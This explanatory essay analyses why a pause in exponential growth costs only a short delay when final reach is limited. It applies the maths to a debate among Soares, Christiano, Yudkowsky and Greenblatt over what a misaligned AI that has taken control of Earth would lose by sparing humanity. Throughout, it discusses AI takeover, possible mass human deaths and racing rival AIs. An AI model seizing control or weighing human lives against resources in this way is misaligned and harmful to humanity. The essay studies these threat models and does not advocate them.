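# Why a pause during exponential growth costs only time when final reach is limited

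## The argument and its five premises

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, and its doubling time is how long it takes to double. An industry of machines that build more machines can grow this way for as long as it finds fresh material and energy. Suppose an AI owns such an industry, the industry doubles every month, and the AI halts all growth for one month near the start. While the doubling continues, the AI then has half of what it would otherwise have had at any given time. Several writers on the dangers of AI nevertheless think the pause would reduce the total the AI will ever own by less than a billionth.

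Both claims can be true if growth has to stop somewhere. In an invented case, the industry starts at one unit, doubles every month, and has material for 1,048,576 units, which is twenty doublings. Without a pause, it is complete after 20 months. With a pause in the first month, the AI has 2,048 units after a year instead of 4,096. The shortfall keeps widening until month 20, when it is 524,288 units, and ends in month 21, when the delayed industry is also complete. Added up over all time, the AI loses about one month's use of the finished industry (own calculation), which is very little if the industry then runs for billions of years.

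An agent's ceiling is the largest amount of resources it can hold, however long it grows. A pause here means a period in which growth stops, after which it resumes from the same level. The delay is how much later the agent reaches a given level of resources because of a pause, a slowdown or a loss. In the example the pause and the delay are both one month, but their lengths can differ.

### Where the question comes from

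The dispute is about a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what its developers and humanity want, that has gained effective control of the Earth. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Nate Soares set out to explain why such an AI would destroy humanity even if it were indifferent to people. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superhuman AI.

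One of Soares's reasons is speed. Plants and animals store energy, and he recalled, while warning that he hadn't redone the calculation in years, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy that a square metre of sunlight delivers in a day. An AI could use that energy to think and design faster or launch faster probes, which would let it reach "extra galaxies" before they crossed the cosmic event horizon, the distance beyond which nothing sent from here can ever arrive because space is expanding. Soares wasn't persuaded by the objection that the Sun holds far more energy than the biosphere, since the AI can take both. Another of his reasons, unrelated to energy, is that a humanity that has just built one superintelligence might build another.

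Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments and asked for quantities. He guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion, and he treated the energy in the biosphere as negligible. He thought delay would be the larger loss for an AI that spared humans. Industrialising as fast as possible would wreck the climate and the human habitat, so the AI would have to go somewhat slower to keep the planet livable. He thought the delay would be closer to a month than a year, or only hours or days on MIRI's own picture of very rapid change.

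Christiano argued that even a tiny wish to keep people alive, or to be rid of them, would therefore outweigh the resources at stake, so the debate should be about whether an AI would have such a wish. He still saw around a 50 percent chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths, and he named cases in which his estimate of those resources would not hold, such as when AIs are at war with each other or in a hurry.

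In his direct reply, Soares did not challenge the estimate of the delay. He doubted that AIs would fight long wars over resources, because he thought a single AI was more likely to gain a decisive advantage early. He also repeated that his post was about an AI that doesn't care at all, and such an AI would not accept even a small loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, made the same point a year later in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He imagined an AI that encloses the Sun in solar collectors and considers leaving a gap so that light still falls on the Earth. The AI would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light through the gap. A man with $170 billion would lose the same share by giving away $77, and he doesn't give $77 to a stranger just because he wouldn't miss it.

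Yudkowsky's figure measures an ongoing loss at one star, while Christiano's measures a delay. But Yudkowsky's conclusion that somebody has to want to accept the loss applies to any small loss. The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the same point. Its page *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* grants that sparing humanity wouldn't be "that expensive" for an AI, but says it wouldn't be free either, so the AI would need a reason to do it. Another page, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, answers "Not in the way that matters." The two camps therefore disagree less about how much an AI would lose by sparing humanity than about whether it would want to, and the argument examined here addresses only the size of the loss.

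Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, later gave a more explicit estimate in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He wrote that the slowdown is probably the main loss from keeping humans alive through an AI's industrial expansion. He thought it would probably last less than a month, and very likely less than a year, and that the AIs would lose well under one billionth of the resources they would eventually reach. He described the notes as low-effort and, like Christiano, gave the figure without a derivation. Readers therefore need to know the assumptions behind the estimate to judge when to trust it.

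### The premises and the conclusion

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. After a pause, growth resumes from the same level at the same rate.
2. Growth ends at a ceiling.
3. The ceiling shrinks only slowly while the agent waits.
4. The agent values what it finally has, and doesn't care how soon it has it.
5. Nothing during the pause destroys the prize or lets another agent take it.

The conclusion is that the pause reduces the agent's final resources by a fraction equal to the length of the delay in years times the fraction by which the ceiling shrinks each year.

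Premise 1 is that the agent loses only time. Its machines still work after the idle month and it has forgotten nothing, so its growth curve undergoes a time shift, which means that it moves later but keeps the same shape and ceiling. If the premise fails, the delay can be much longer than the pause. Machines might rust, or sparing the Earth might force the AI onto a slower route. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes worried about the slower route, since an AI that must start from the Moon and Mercury may face holdups that an AI using the Earth would avoid. In the invented case above, a 10 percent longer doubling time stretches a 20-month climb to 22 months, even without a pause (own calculation). Greenblatt replied that the AI could grow at full speed until it could build shelters, stop while it moved people into them, and then finish the expansion. That plan would replace most of the slow route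 with a short pause, although people would end up in shelters and the Earth might not survive as a habitat.

Premise 2 includes a ceiling because an agent can reach only a limited amount of matter and energy. Without a ceiling, an agent that pauses for one doubling time will always have half as much as it would have had without the pause. That growth levels off is not very controversial in this debate. Two commenters on Soares's post disagreed about how fast AI would improve, but both accepted that real growth follows an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat at the end. However, growth might level off very late, and the conclusion holds only if the agent gets near its ceiling while it still has a long future in which to use what it has.

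The limit on an agent's final reach falls during a pause because the expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach. If the limit were fixed, a patient agent would lose nothing by waiting. To this extent, Soares is right that moving faster lets the agent reach more galaxies. Premise 3 concerns how many galaxies a delay loses. In the comments, Greenblatt gave a figure of roughly one part in a billion for delays of up to a few years. The loss from a month's pause would be large if the limit instead fell by 1 percent a month.

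Premise 4 concerns the AI's patience. Many agents value a benefit less the later it comes, and their discount rate is how much less they value it for each year of delay. An AI with a discount rate of 1 percent loses about 1 percent of the value of its whole future when that future starts a year late, which is ten million times a loss of one part in a billion (own calculation). For an impatient AI, then, the loss from a pause depends mainly on its discount rate, and the slow shrinkage of the ceiling hardly matters. Greenblatt explicitly excludes from his estimate any AI that would lose much more than one part in a million of that value from a month's delay.

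The same premise also depends on the agent valuing resources by quantity, wherever they are. Christiano mentioned an AI that wants to turn the Earth in particular into a giant datacentre. That AI wouldn't care that the Earth is tiny compared with the galaxies, because it wants the Earth itself.

Christiano thought conflict was the most important case in which speed matters. If all the AIs expand a couple of days later, their combined final holdings barely change, but an AI that expands a couple of days before its rivals may end up with a much larger share. He considered this the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, and Greenblatt also makes an exception for an industrial race between AIs that can't coordinate. Premise 5 rules out such races, Soares's second superintelligence, and any accident that ends the AI's future while it waits. The hazard rate is the yearly probability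 of an event that destroys an agent's future or takes it away. If the premise is false, the agent also has to count the chance of losing everything during the pause. Even a one-in-a-million chance is an expected loss a thousand times larger than a billionth of the final resources (own calculation).

This last comparison has some slack, because only danger that the pause itself adds should count against pausing. A risk the AI would face on the same dates whether or not it was growing is no reason to hurry. The humans it spares do add risk, but Christiano wrote that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to bring the chance of serious trouble from humans well below one in a billion. Soares had argued in the post that killing people is easier than guarding against them. That may also be true, but an AI that would rather not kill them can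 guard against them instead if doing so takes few enough resources.

If all five premises hold, the share of final resources lost to a pause does not depend on the doubling time. An industry that doubles every month and one that doubles every ten years lose the same share to a one-month delay. If each year of delay loses one part in a billion, a month loses about one part in twelve billion (own calculation). The pause leaves the faster-growing industry at half the size it would otherwise have been, but only while it is still growing.

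The conclusion expresses the loss as a share, and some readers of Greenblatt's notes objected that this is the wrong measure because a billionth of all reachable galaxies is still a great many galaxies. One commenter supposed that preserving the Earth meant giving up a single galaxy, with its hundred billion stars, and asked why an AI with only a slight liking for humans would do that. Greenblatt answered that he meant an AI willing to set aside a billionth of its resources however rich it turned out to be. He conceded that an AI that instead compares the Earth with whatever else it could do with the galaxy might well prefer the galaxy.

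## How a pause shifts a growth curve

The argument's first premise is that a pause delays an agent's growth without otherwise changing it. Let R(t) be the resources the agent would have at time t if it never paused. If it pauses for a time d and then resumes, it has R(t − d) at every later time. On a graph, the curve after the pause is shifted to the right by d. For example, an agent that would have owned a thousand factories on 1 March, but paused for all of January, owns that many on 1 April.

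A pause of length d shifts the growth curve later by d whenever the speed of growth depends only on how much the agent already has. When the pause ends, the agent has the same industry as when it began, and an industry of that size grows at the same speed whatever the date. The agent therefore goes through the same stages in the same order, d later. If R is the amount the agent has, then dR/dt = f(R). The date doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so any curve that satisfies the equation still satisfies it when shifted later in time.

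The timing of the pause also doesn't affect the later path. After month 30, the agent is on the same curve whether it paused for a month in month 2 or in month 30, even though compounding makes the earlier pause look worse.

Under exponential growth, R(t) = R₀e^(gt), where R₀ is the starting level and g is the growth rate, the continuous rate of exponential growth. The doubling time is 0.693 divided by g. Putting t − d in place of t gives

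R(t − d) = e^(−gd) × R(t).

After a pause, the paused path is e^(−gd) times the unpaused path on every later date, where g is the growth rate and d is the length of the pause. A pause of one doubling time halves it, and a pause of twelve doubling times divides it by 4,096. This factor stays fixed as long as growth stays exponential, while the absolute gap doubles every doubling time. The longer pause is both a 4,096-fold loss when the curves are compared on the same date and a delay of twelve doubling times when they are compared at the same level.

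A ceiling changes the same-date comparison and leaves the delay alone. The standard S-shaped curve for growth under a ceiling K is the logistic curve:

R(t) = K / (1 + Ae^(−gt)), with A = K/R₀ − 1.

Dividing the paused path by the unpaused one gives (1 + Ae^(−gt)) / (1 + Ae^(gd)e^(−gt)). Early on, the terms containing A are much larger than 1, so the ratio is about e^(−gd), as before. Later, those terms become negligible and the ratio is close to 1. The absolute gap between the paths widens until shortly after the unpaused curve passes half the ceiling, then closes. At its widest, the gap is 17 percent of the ceiling for a pause of one doubling time and 97 percent for a pause of twelve (own calculation).

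Hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself rises as the agent gets bigger, behaves the same way. The simplest version is dR/dt = cR², with c a constant, and its curve goes to infinity on a finite date. The equation doesn't depend on the date, so a pause of length d moves the date when the curve becomes infinite back by d. As the original date approaches, the ratio of the unpaused agent's resources to the paused agent's grows without limit, a much larger same-date gap than exponential growth ever produces. But real resources can't become infinite, and if a ceiling is what stops the growth, the paused agent reaches it d late.

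### A climb of 44 doublings

An example with real quantities shows how large the gap gets before it closes. World energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025 (Energy Institute, *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*, 2026), an average of 1.9 × 10¹³ watts (own calculation). In this example, an AI starts with 2 × 10¹³ watts, about what humanity uses, and its ceiling is the whole output of the Sun. The International Astronomical Union (IAU, 2015) recommends a standard value of 3.828 × 10²⁶ watts for that output, rounded here to 3.8 × 10²⁶. Astronomers call a civilisation that uses energy at this rate Type II on the Kardashev scale (*The Search for Technosignatures*, 2026). An agent that can reach other stars has a much higher ceiling, but one star is enough to show the mechanism.

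The ceiling is about 19 trillion times the starting level, and that is only about 44 doublings (own calculation).

The time needed for 44 doublings depends on the growth rate. Human energy use has grown by about 2 percent a year over the industrial era, according to *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024). At that rate, one doubling takes 35 years and 44 take about 1,500 years (own calculation). In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, for whom the scale is named, assumed 1 percent growth and arrived at about 3,200 years. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026), which reports his figure, disputes the method. It finds that his 1 percent curve diverges substantially from six decades of energy data, and that the data are not enough to distinguish a straight line from an exponential curve whose rate is free to vary.

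That objection is fair when applied to forecasts of humanity's future. It matters less here because the example only supposes an automated industry that doubles every month, about 420 times as fast as human energy use doubles at 2 percent growth a year. Nobody has observed such an industry. The example assumes this rate to make the pause look as damaging as possible on any given date.

The table shows the industry's resources in watts (own calculation) on a logistic curve with no pause, a one-month pause and a one-year pause. Both pauses start at month 0. Christiano, commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?*, and Greenblatt, in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, used these two lengths to measure the delay.

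| Month | No pause | One-month pause | One-year pause | No pause divided by one-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 × 10¹³ | 2.0 × 10¹³ | 2.0 × 10¹³ | 1 |
| 12 | 8.2 × 10¹⁶ | 4.1 × 10¹⁶ | 2.0 × 10¹³ | 4,096 |
| 24 | 3.4 × 10²⁰ | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 8.2 × 10¹⁶ | 4,096 |
| 36 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 6.9 × 10²³ | 3.4 × 10²⁰ | 4,081 |
| 44 | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 8.6 × 10²² | 2,127 |
| 48 | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 260 |
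| 56 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 |
| 60 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.07 |
| 72 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.00 |

For three years the AI that paused for a year looks hopelessly behind. At month 44 it has less than a two-thousandth of what it could have had. A year later it has half the Sun's output, as it would have had at month 44 without the pause, and by month 72 the two paths agree to within a few parts in a hundred thousand. (Because a logistic curve slows down as it nears the ceiling, month 44 is when the unpaused AI reaches about half the ceiling, and it needs several more months to get close to the top.)

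### When a pause costs more or less than its own length

The time shift depends on the agent being in the same position after the pause as before it. R is a single number, but an industry has many parts, including mines, robots, half-built factories and technical knowledge, and all of them have to stay unchanged during the pause.

Some skills may decay during a pause. If this makes each doubling take 2 percent longer for the rest of the growth period, the AI in the example loses almost another month on top of a one-month pause (own calculation). This estimate is on the high side, because an AI with good records presumably forgets less than a human workforce and could relearn lost skills long before growth ends.

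Other parts may improve during a pause, because an AI that stops building can continue its research. Suppose it spends a 30-day pause on research that cuts its doubling time from 30 days to 29. Over 44 doublings it saves 44 days, so it reaches the ceiling two weeks earlier than it would have with neither the pause nor the research (own calculation). This gain shouldn't count as a benefit of pausing if the AI could have done the same research while its industry grew. But because research can continue during the pause, the delay can be shorter than the pause itself.

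Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) considers moving "the entire internal clock of civilisation" forward by a year. It says that if only some fields moved ahead, those left behind might slow them down. The reverse should apply to a pause. If one sector stops while the others continue, their progress may help it recover part of the lost time when it restarts.

Build times also complicate the effect of a pause. If a machine takes six months to build, this month's growth depends on decisions made six months ago as well as on the present level. If an AI freezes its half-built machines along with everything else, its growth curve still just shifts later. If it only stops ordering new machines, it keeps growing for a while and later has a gap in deliveries.

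Finally, the effect of a pause can depend on when it happens. With present rockets, good opportunities to send cargo from Earth to Mars come about every 26 months. An agent that depended on them might lose nothing from a month's pause, or might miss one and wait two years for the next. Growth then depends on the date as well as the present level, so the formula R(t − d) fails.

### Turning losses and slowdowns into delay

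An agent may also lose part of what it has or grow more slowly for a time. Both setbacks can be expressed as delays and so compared with a pause.

Suppose an accident destroys a share x of the AI's industry, once, during exponential growth. The AI is left with 1 − x of its former level, which is a level it had already passed some time before, and it has to climb back from there. The number of doublings it must repeat is

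log₂(1 / (1 − x)).

If the industry doubles every month, losing 10 percent of it sets growth back 0.15 doublings, or between four and five days. Losing half sets it back one doubling, or a month. Losing 99 percent sets it back 6.6 doublings, less than a sixth of the number needed to grow from humanity's present energy use to the output of the Sun (own calculation). The same formula covers decay during a pause. If a fifth of the machines rust away in an idle month, the delay is about 1.3 months instead of one.

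Unlike the delay from a pause, the delay from a loss of industry is shorter when growth is faster. Losing 99 percent of its industry would delay the AI in the example by less than seven months, but at humanity's growth rate of 2 percent a year, recovering from the same loss would take about 230 years (own calculation).

The formula treats the surviving industry as a smaller copy of the original, which is reasonable if the damage is spread evenly. If the lost 10 percent includes every factory that makes computer chips, the AI may have to stop growing until it has rebuilt them, and the delay could be much longer than five days. The formula also doesn't apply when the agent permanently gives up part of the ceiling, as the AI in Yudkowsky's example does by letting some sunlight through to the Earth.

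If the growth rate falls by a share s for a time D, the agent grows only as much as it normally would in (1 − s)D, so the delay is sD. Growing 10 percent more slowly for three years therefore causes a delay of 0.3 years. In the example, the AI completes 32.4 doublings in those three years instead of 36. It is then behind by a factor of about 12, and it reaches the ceiling 3.6 months late (own calculation).

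These delays add up. A month's pause, a one-off loss of 10 percent and a three-year slowdown of 10 percent together delay the AI by a little under five months.

When growth has a ceiling, even a permanent slowdown causes only a limited delay, because the agent stops falling further behind once it reaches the ceiling. If the growth rate of the AI in the example is permanently 10 percent lower, the 44 doublings take 49 months, which is a delay of about five months. A permanent slowdown would be much worse than a temporary one only for an agent whose climb takes up most of its future.

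### What a delay takes from the total

What the AI loses by reaching its ceiling a month late depends on what it is trying to maximise.

If only the final level matters, a month-long pause makes no difference, apart from however much the expansion of the universe lowers the limit during that month.

An agent may instead care about a stock that it gathers and eventually uses up. The iron in an asteroid is still there a month later, so a delay loses only what decays or escapes while the agent waits. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Toby Ord mentions a suggestion that the limits on a civilisation may work like this. It might spread out early to secure resources but create almost nothing of value with them until much later, when it can use the energy more efficiently. The amount it had secured by then would matter, and a month's delay near the start would barely change that amount.

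An AI that wants to maximize its total output up to a fixed end date does lose something through a delay, because sunlight that nobody collects is gone. Ord, a philosopher who works on humanity's long-term future, gives a clear account of how much. He draws the value of humanity at each moment as a curve, v(t), so that the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. An "advancement", in his terms, shifts the future part of the curve to the left by a short time δt, so that every level arrives sooner. A delay shifts it to the right and leaves a gap at the start. Ord thinks the most natural way to fill the gap is with a flat stretch at the present level, which makes his delay a pause.

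If the end date τ stays fixed, an advancement is worth approximately

(v_τ − v₀) × δt,

where v₀ is the value per year now and v_τ the value per year at the end. The advanced future skips a short stretch at today's level and gains an equally long stretch at the final level. A delay of length d does the reverse and costs about (v_τ − v₀) × d. When the final level is far above the present one, that is roughly d times the ceiling.

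Ord writes about the value of humanity's future, but his arithmetic works for anything that can be added up over time, provided that a unit counts the same whenever it comes. An agent that discounts the future needs a different sum. Ord's formula is an approximation. For an advancement, it requires that the curve hardly changes within the time δt at either end, and an industry that doubles every month breaks that condition at the start. For a pause, the formula is almost exact, because the inserted stretch is flat by construction and the stretch cut off at the end lies on the plateau (own calculation).

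In the example, a one-month pause loses a month of the Sun's whole output, about 10³³ joules. That is more than a trillion years of humanity's energy supply at the 2025 rate, but only about one part in twelve billion of the total if the AI goes on collecting the Sun's output for a billion years (own calculations). The absolute loss doesn't grow with the length of the future, as Ord points out for advancements, so the lost share shrinks the longer the future lasts. He estimates that the Earth will stay habitable for roughly a billion years, and thinks that descendants who moved to other stars could last at least a thousand times as long. Over a trillion years, a month is about one part in twelve trillion. If the end came in only a century, the share would be nearer one part in 1,200, and if it came during the steep part of the climb, the pause could halve the total.

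The date of a pause affects this total slightly. A pause of length d at level R reduces the total by (K − R) × d, because the industry keeps running at R during the pause. Pausing for a month at month 40, when the AI already has about 5 percent of the ceiling, therefore loses about 5 percent less output than pausing at the beginning. By contrast, destroying half of the industry on a logistic curve reduces the total by one doubling time of full output, whether it happens in the first month or after the AI has reached the ceiling (own calculation).

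All of this assumes a fixed end date. Ord also works out the case in which the end date moves with the rest of the curve. An advancement is then worth about −v₀ × δt, because it skips a stretch at today's level and gains nothing at the end. A pause instead increases the total by a stretch of output at the starting level, which is tiny for the AI in the example. Forethought gives examples of both kinds of ending. The Sun burning out and an asteroid impact come on dates that don't depend on progress, while a civilisation that exhausts its resources or destroys itself with its own technology brings its end closer by advancing faster.

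Greenblatt's estimate of a loss well under a billionth covers only the AI's final reach, not the output it misses while still growing. For an AI that wants output over a billion years, the total loss from a month's delay is still well under a billionth, but a year's delay loses a billionth in missed output alone.

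## How light speed and cosmic expansion limit final reach

Greenblatt's estimate that a delay of probably less than a month would reduce an AI's final resources by well under a billionth assumes that those resources have a limit and that the limit falls very slowly during the delay. In the example of 44 doublings, the limit was the Sun's output, but an AI that can build starships has no reason to stop at one star. Its final resources depend on how much of the universe it can reach. Nothing travels faster than light, and space is expanding at an accelerating rate. These two facts are enough to calculate the limit.

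They also divide the AI's growth into three phases. Its industry keeps doubling while there is unused matter and energy nearby. After that, it can grow only by travelling, and the volume it has reached increases as the cube of travel time. Eventually, the expansion of space carries the remaining galaxies out of range, and the region stops growing. If the industry doubles monthly, a one-year pause leaves it 4,096 times smaller during the doubling phase, 0.3 percent smaller after a thousand years of travel, and about one part in five billion smaller in the end.

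### How long the doubling can last

The most detailed study of the step from one star to many galaxies is *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013). It addresses the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any aliens. If crossing between galaxies is easy, civilisations in millions of other galaxies could have reached the Milky Way by now, which makes their absence harder to explain. To show that it is easy, Armstrong and Sandberg designed a launch that humanity might carry out, assuming that machines will eventually be able to do whatever nature does and that any task can be automated.

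The launch is powered by a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, made from material mined on Mercury. The plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. A third of the sunlight becomes usable power, and a tenth of that power is used to launch rock into space. Half of the rock is usable, and turning it into working collectors takes five years. The new collectors beam power back to Mercury, where it is used to launch more rock. On these assumptions, Mercury is completely dismantled after 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years.

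The collecting area grows from one square kilometre to 4.2 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres, which takes 55 doublings at an average of just under seven months each. The Sun gives off enough energy in about 80 minutes to pull Mercury apart against its own gravity (own calculations), so nearly all of the 31 years goes into building up from a tiny start.

*Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) also estimates that a Dyson swarm could be built in decades, but argues that a large one probably wouldn't last, because without active steering of the collectors, one collision could set off a cascade of others. This is a serious problem for a civilisation that plans to live off its swarm for a billion years, but it matters much less for a launch, which needs the swarm only briefly.

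Armstrong and Sandberg give each probe a payload of 30 grams, a machine that can land on an asteroid and build copies of itself. Their model is the acorn, which can weigh a gram and builds a tree that makes more acorns. Electromagnetic guns fire the probe from the solar system, so it needs fuel only for braking when it arrives. The table shows their three designs with braking rockets. (The distances are converted from parsecs, and the galaxy counts include only bright galaxies.)

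| Braking rocket | Launch speed | Farthest reach, billion light years | Galaxies reached | Swarm output needed to launch at all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% of light speed | 4.0 | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% of light speed | 7.6 | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% of light speed | 13.3 | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The payload's mass is the least certain number here. If it weighs 500 tons, the paper's upper bound, based on a 1980 design for a self-copying probe, the same launches need between 938 and 11,400 years of the swarm's output. According to the paper, dust inside the Milky Way may also make it impossible to launch straight from the Sun, in which case the probes would need staging points a few kiloparsecs outside the galaxy (a kiloparsec is about 3,260 light years). So the six hours may well be wrong by a very large factor. This doesn't matter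 much because of the cosmology described below.

Light speed eventually stops the doubling, however fast the industry is. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) calculate when in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*. Suppose a civilisation uses all the starlight in a ball of radius X. Its power is proportional to X³, so to keep growing at rate g, its edge must move outward at speed gX/3. This speed increases with X and reaches the speed of light, c, at X = 3c/g. With growth of 3 percent a year, this happens at a radius of 100 light years, about 1,300 years from now. At 15 percent, their figure for the recent growth of AI's electricity demand, it happens at 20 light years, after about 240 years.

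The forecast extrapolates a few years of data-centre statistics over centuries, so its dates are unreliable. The geometry is sound, though, and faster growth hits the limit at a shorter distance. An industry that doubles every month would hit it at about a third of a light year, less than a tenth of the way to the nearest star after the Sun (own calculation), so its monthly doubling would end before it reached another star.

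### Growth by travel

From then on the AI gains resources by arriving at them. Suppose its ships leave in all directions at a constant speed v. After t years they have reached a ball of radius vt, whose volume is (4/3)π(vt)³. If they leave d years late, the radius on the same date is v(t − d), and the missing share of the volume is

1 − (1 − d/t)³ ≈ 3d/t,

as long as d is short compared with t. The ships' speed cancels out. A one-year pause costs 27 percent of the volume after ten years of travel, 3 percent after a century, 0.3 percent after a thousand years and three parts in a million after a million years (own calculation).

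An agent whose size grows with the cube of time can pause and later recover most of its lost size relative to one that never paused, even if growth has no ceiling. An agent that keeps doubling forever never recovers that ratio. Under cubic growth the absolute gap still widens, because the late agent lacks a thin outer shell whose area increases with the square of time. But the ball inside the shell grows faster, so the missing fraction shrinks.

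Volume is only a rough stand-in for resources. The Milky Way's stars lie mostly in a disc, so once the ships have crossed its thickness, their holdings grow more like the square of time, and the loss is about 2d/t. Beyond the edge of the galaxy, the ships cross long stretches with almost nothing to gain. The cube law fits well only on scales of roughly 300 million light years or more, where matter is spread fairly evenly.

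### The limit set by expanding space

In an expanding universe, the share lost to a pause stops falling because the ships eventually can no longer reach new regions. If space were not expanding, the share would keep falling towards zero.

Galaxies behave like marks on a rubber band that somebody is stretching. The distance between two marks increases although neither mark moves along the band. Astronomers handle this with comoving distance, which labels every galaxy with its distance today and keeps the label as space stretches. A galaxy at a comoving distance of a billion light years stays at a billion, apart from small motions of its own, however far away it really gets. (Gravity holds close neighbours together against the stretching, so the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which includes the Milky Way, stay near each other.)

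Light covers one comoving light year per year today. Once space has stretched to twice its present scale, light needs two years for the same step, and at ten times the present scale it needs ten. On the standard model of cosmology, lengths will eventually double every 12 billion years. A ray of light that leaves now therefore makes less and less progress against the grid of galaxies, and the total adds up to a finite distance:

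R = ∫ c dt / a(t), taken from now to the infinite future,

where a(t) is the scale of space relative to today. If space doubled every 12 billion years starting now, the total would be 12 divided by 0.693, or 17.3 billion light years (own calculation). The true figure is a little lower, because expansion is proportionally somewhat faster now than it will be later.

Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts this limit at 16.5 billion light years. He calls the region inside it the affectable universe, because a light signal sent from here now could eventually reach any point inside the region but none outside. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, gets 16.6 billion from slightly different measurements. The region's boundary is the event horizon that Soares mentioned. Davis (2026), in *The Expanding Universe*, explains that this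 horizon exists only if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. The standard model predicts that it will, although recent surveys have found hints that the dark energy behind the acceleration may vary over time. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble telescope's famous long-exposure images are already beyond the horizon. Telescopes can still detect their old light, but no ship that leaves today can reach them.

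Ord estimates that the affectable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 percent of those astronomers could in principle observe. Each year it loses about one part in five billion of its volume, or three galaxies.

The yearly loss takes two steps to derive. A ray that leaves next year misses the one light year that it would have covered this year and then follows the same course, so the radius shrinks by one light year. The volume goes as the cube of the radius, so its relative loss is three times as large:

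3 × 1 / 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1 / 5,500,000,000,

which Ord rounds to one part in five billion. This is the formula 3d/t again, with the distance light can still travel in place of the elapsed time. On any date, the share lost to a one-year pause is three light years divided by the comoving distance that light could have covered since the original launch date. That distance never exceeds 16.5 billion light years, so the share never falls below one part in 5.5 billion (own calculation).

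Ord gives these losses for longer waits:

| Delay before departure | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 10 million years | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |
| 150 billion years | about 99.9999997% |

In the last row, only the Local Group is left. The loss is proportional to the delay for delays of up to about a hundred million years, so it can be scaled down to short pauses. A one-month delay loses one part in 66 billion, and the loss reaches one billionth at five and a half years (own calculations). These results support both of Greenblatt's figures, which are roughly a billionth for delays of up to a few years and well under a billionth for a delay of less than a month.

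The loss of three galaxies a year is an average. Galaxies sit in groups and clusters, and a whole cluster drops out of reach at about the same time. A month's pause loses a quarter of a galaxy on average (own calculation), but most such pauses would lose no galaxies, and an occasional one would lose a large cluster.

The errors in the launch study hardly change the final reach. At 2 percent growth a year, humanity's historical pace, it takes about 1,500 years to reach the point of using the Sun's full output, compared with about four years for an industry that doubles monthly. That difference reduces the final reach by a third of a millionth. Launching 500-ton payloads for 11,400 years reduces it by about two millionths (own calculations). An AI that wants galaxies can be wrong about its industrial growth by a factor of several hundred and still end up with practically the same number of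 them.

Olson describes the 16.5 billion light years as a budget of travel distance that any time-consuming process draws on. If the ships leave after a pause of d years and then travel at a steady fraction f of light speed, they can get as far as f × (R − d), with d in light years. Delays along the way also use up the budget. If an expansion moved in short hops and stopped a thousand times, for 30 years each, to build new ships, the stops would use up to 30,000 light years, or 30,000 times as much as a one-year pause at the start (own calculation). This is one reason Armstrong and Sandberg prefer to aim a probe directly at every galaxy.

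Some agents may want only the part of the universe from which their colonies can still report home. Olson shows that for ships close to light speed this is one eighth of the final volume. Its radius is a fixed fraction of R, so waiting shrinks both by the same proportion (own calculation). An agent that cares only about the Local Group loses nothing to cosmic expansion by waiting, because those galaxies will always stay within its reach.

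The agent approaches its ceiling very slowly. On Ord's figures, ships travelling at any constant speed get to half of the galaxies they can reach within 30 billion years, 90 percent within 60 billion and 99 percent within 100 billion. Premise 2 requires the agent to get near its ceiling while most of its future still lies ahead. The smallest stars burn for trillions of years, and new stars will keep forming for at least a trillion, so if the agent can last that long, it will have time to use what it has reached.

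Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, measures the loss as a share, as Greenblatt does, and for that reason rejects a "grand strategy of haste".

### Slower ships and better ships

This calculation uses light signals, and no real ship travels that fast. A slower ship can reach much less matter, but the share lost to waiting stays the same. At 10 percent of light speed, a ship gets a tenth as far as light does, so it can reach a thousandth of the matter. For ships at a steady fraction f of light speed, the reachable radius is f times as large and shrinks by f light years each year, so f cancels when the yearly loss is divided by the radius. Ord finds much the same proportions for any speed between 2 and 100 percent of light speed. Below 2 percent, the result depends heavily on which galaxies are nearby, and below about 0.2 percent a ship may never escape the Milky Way.

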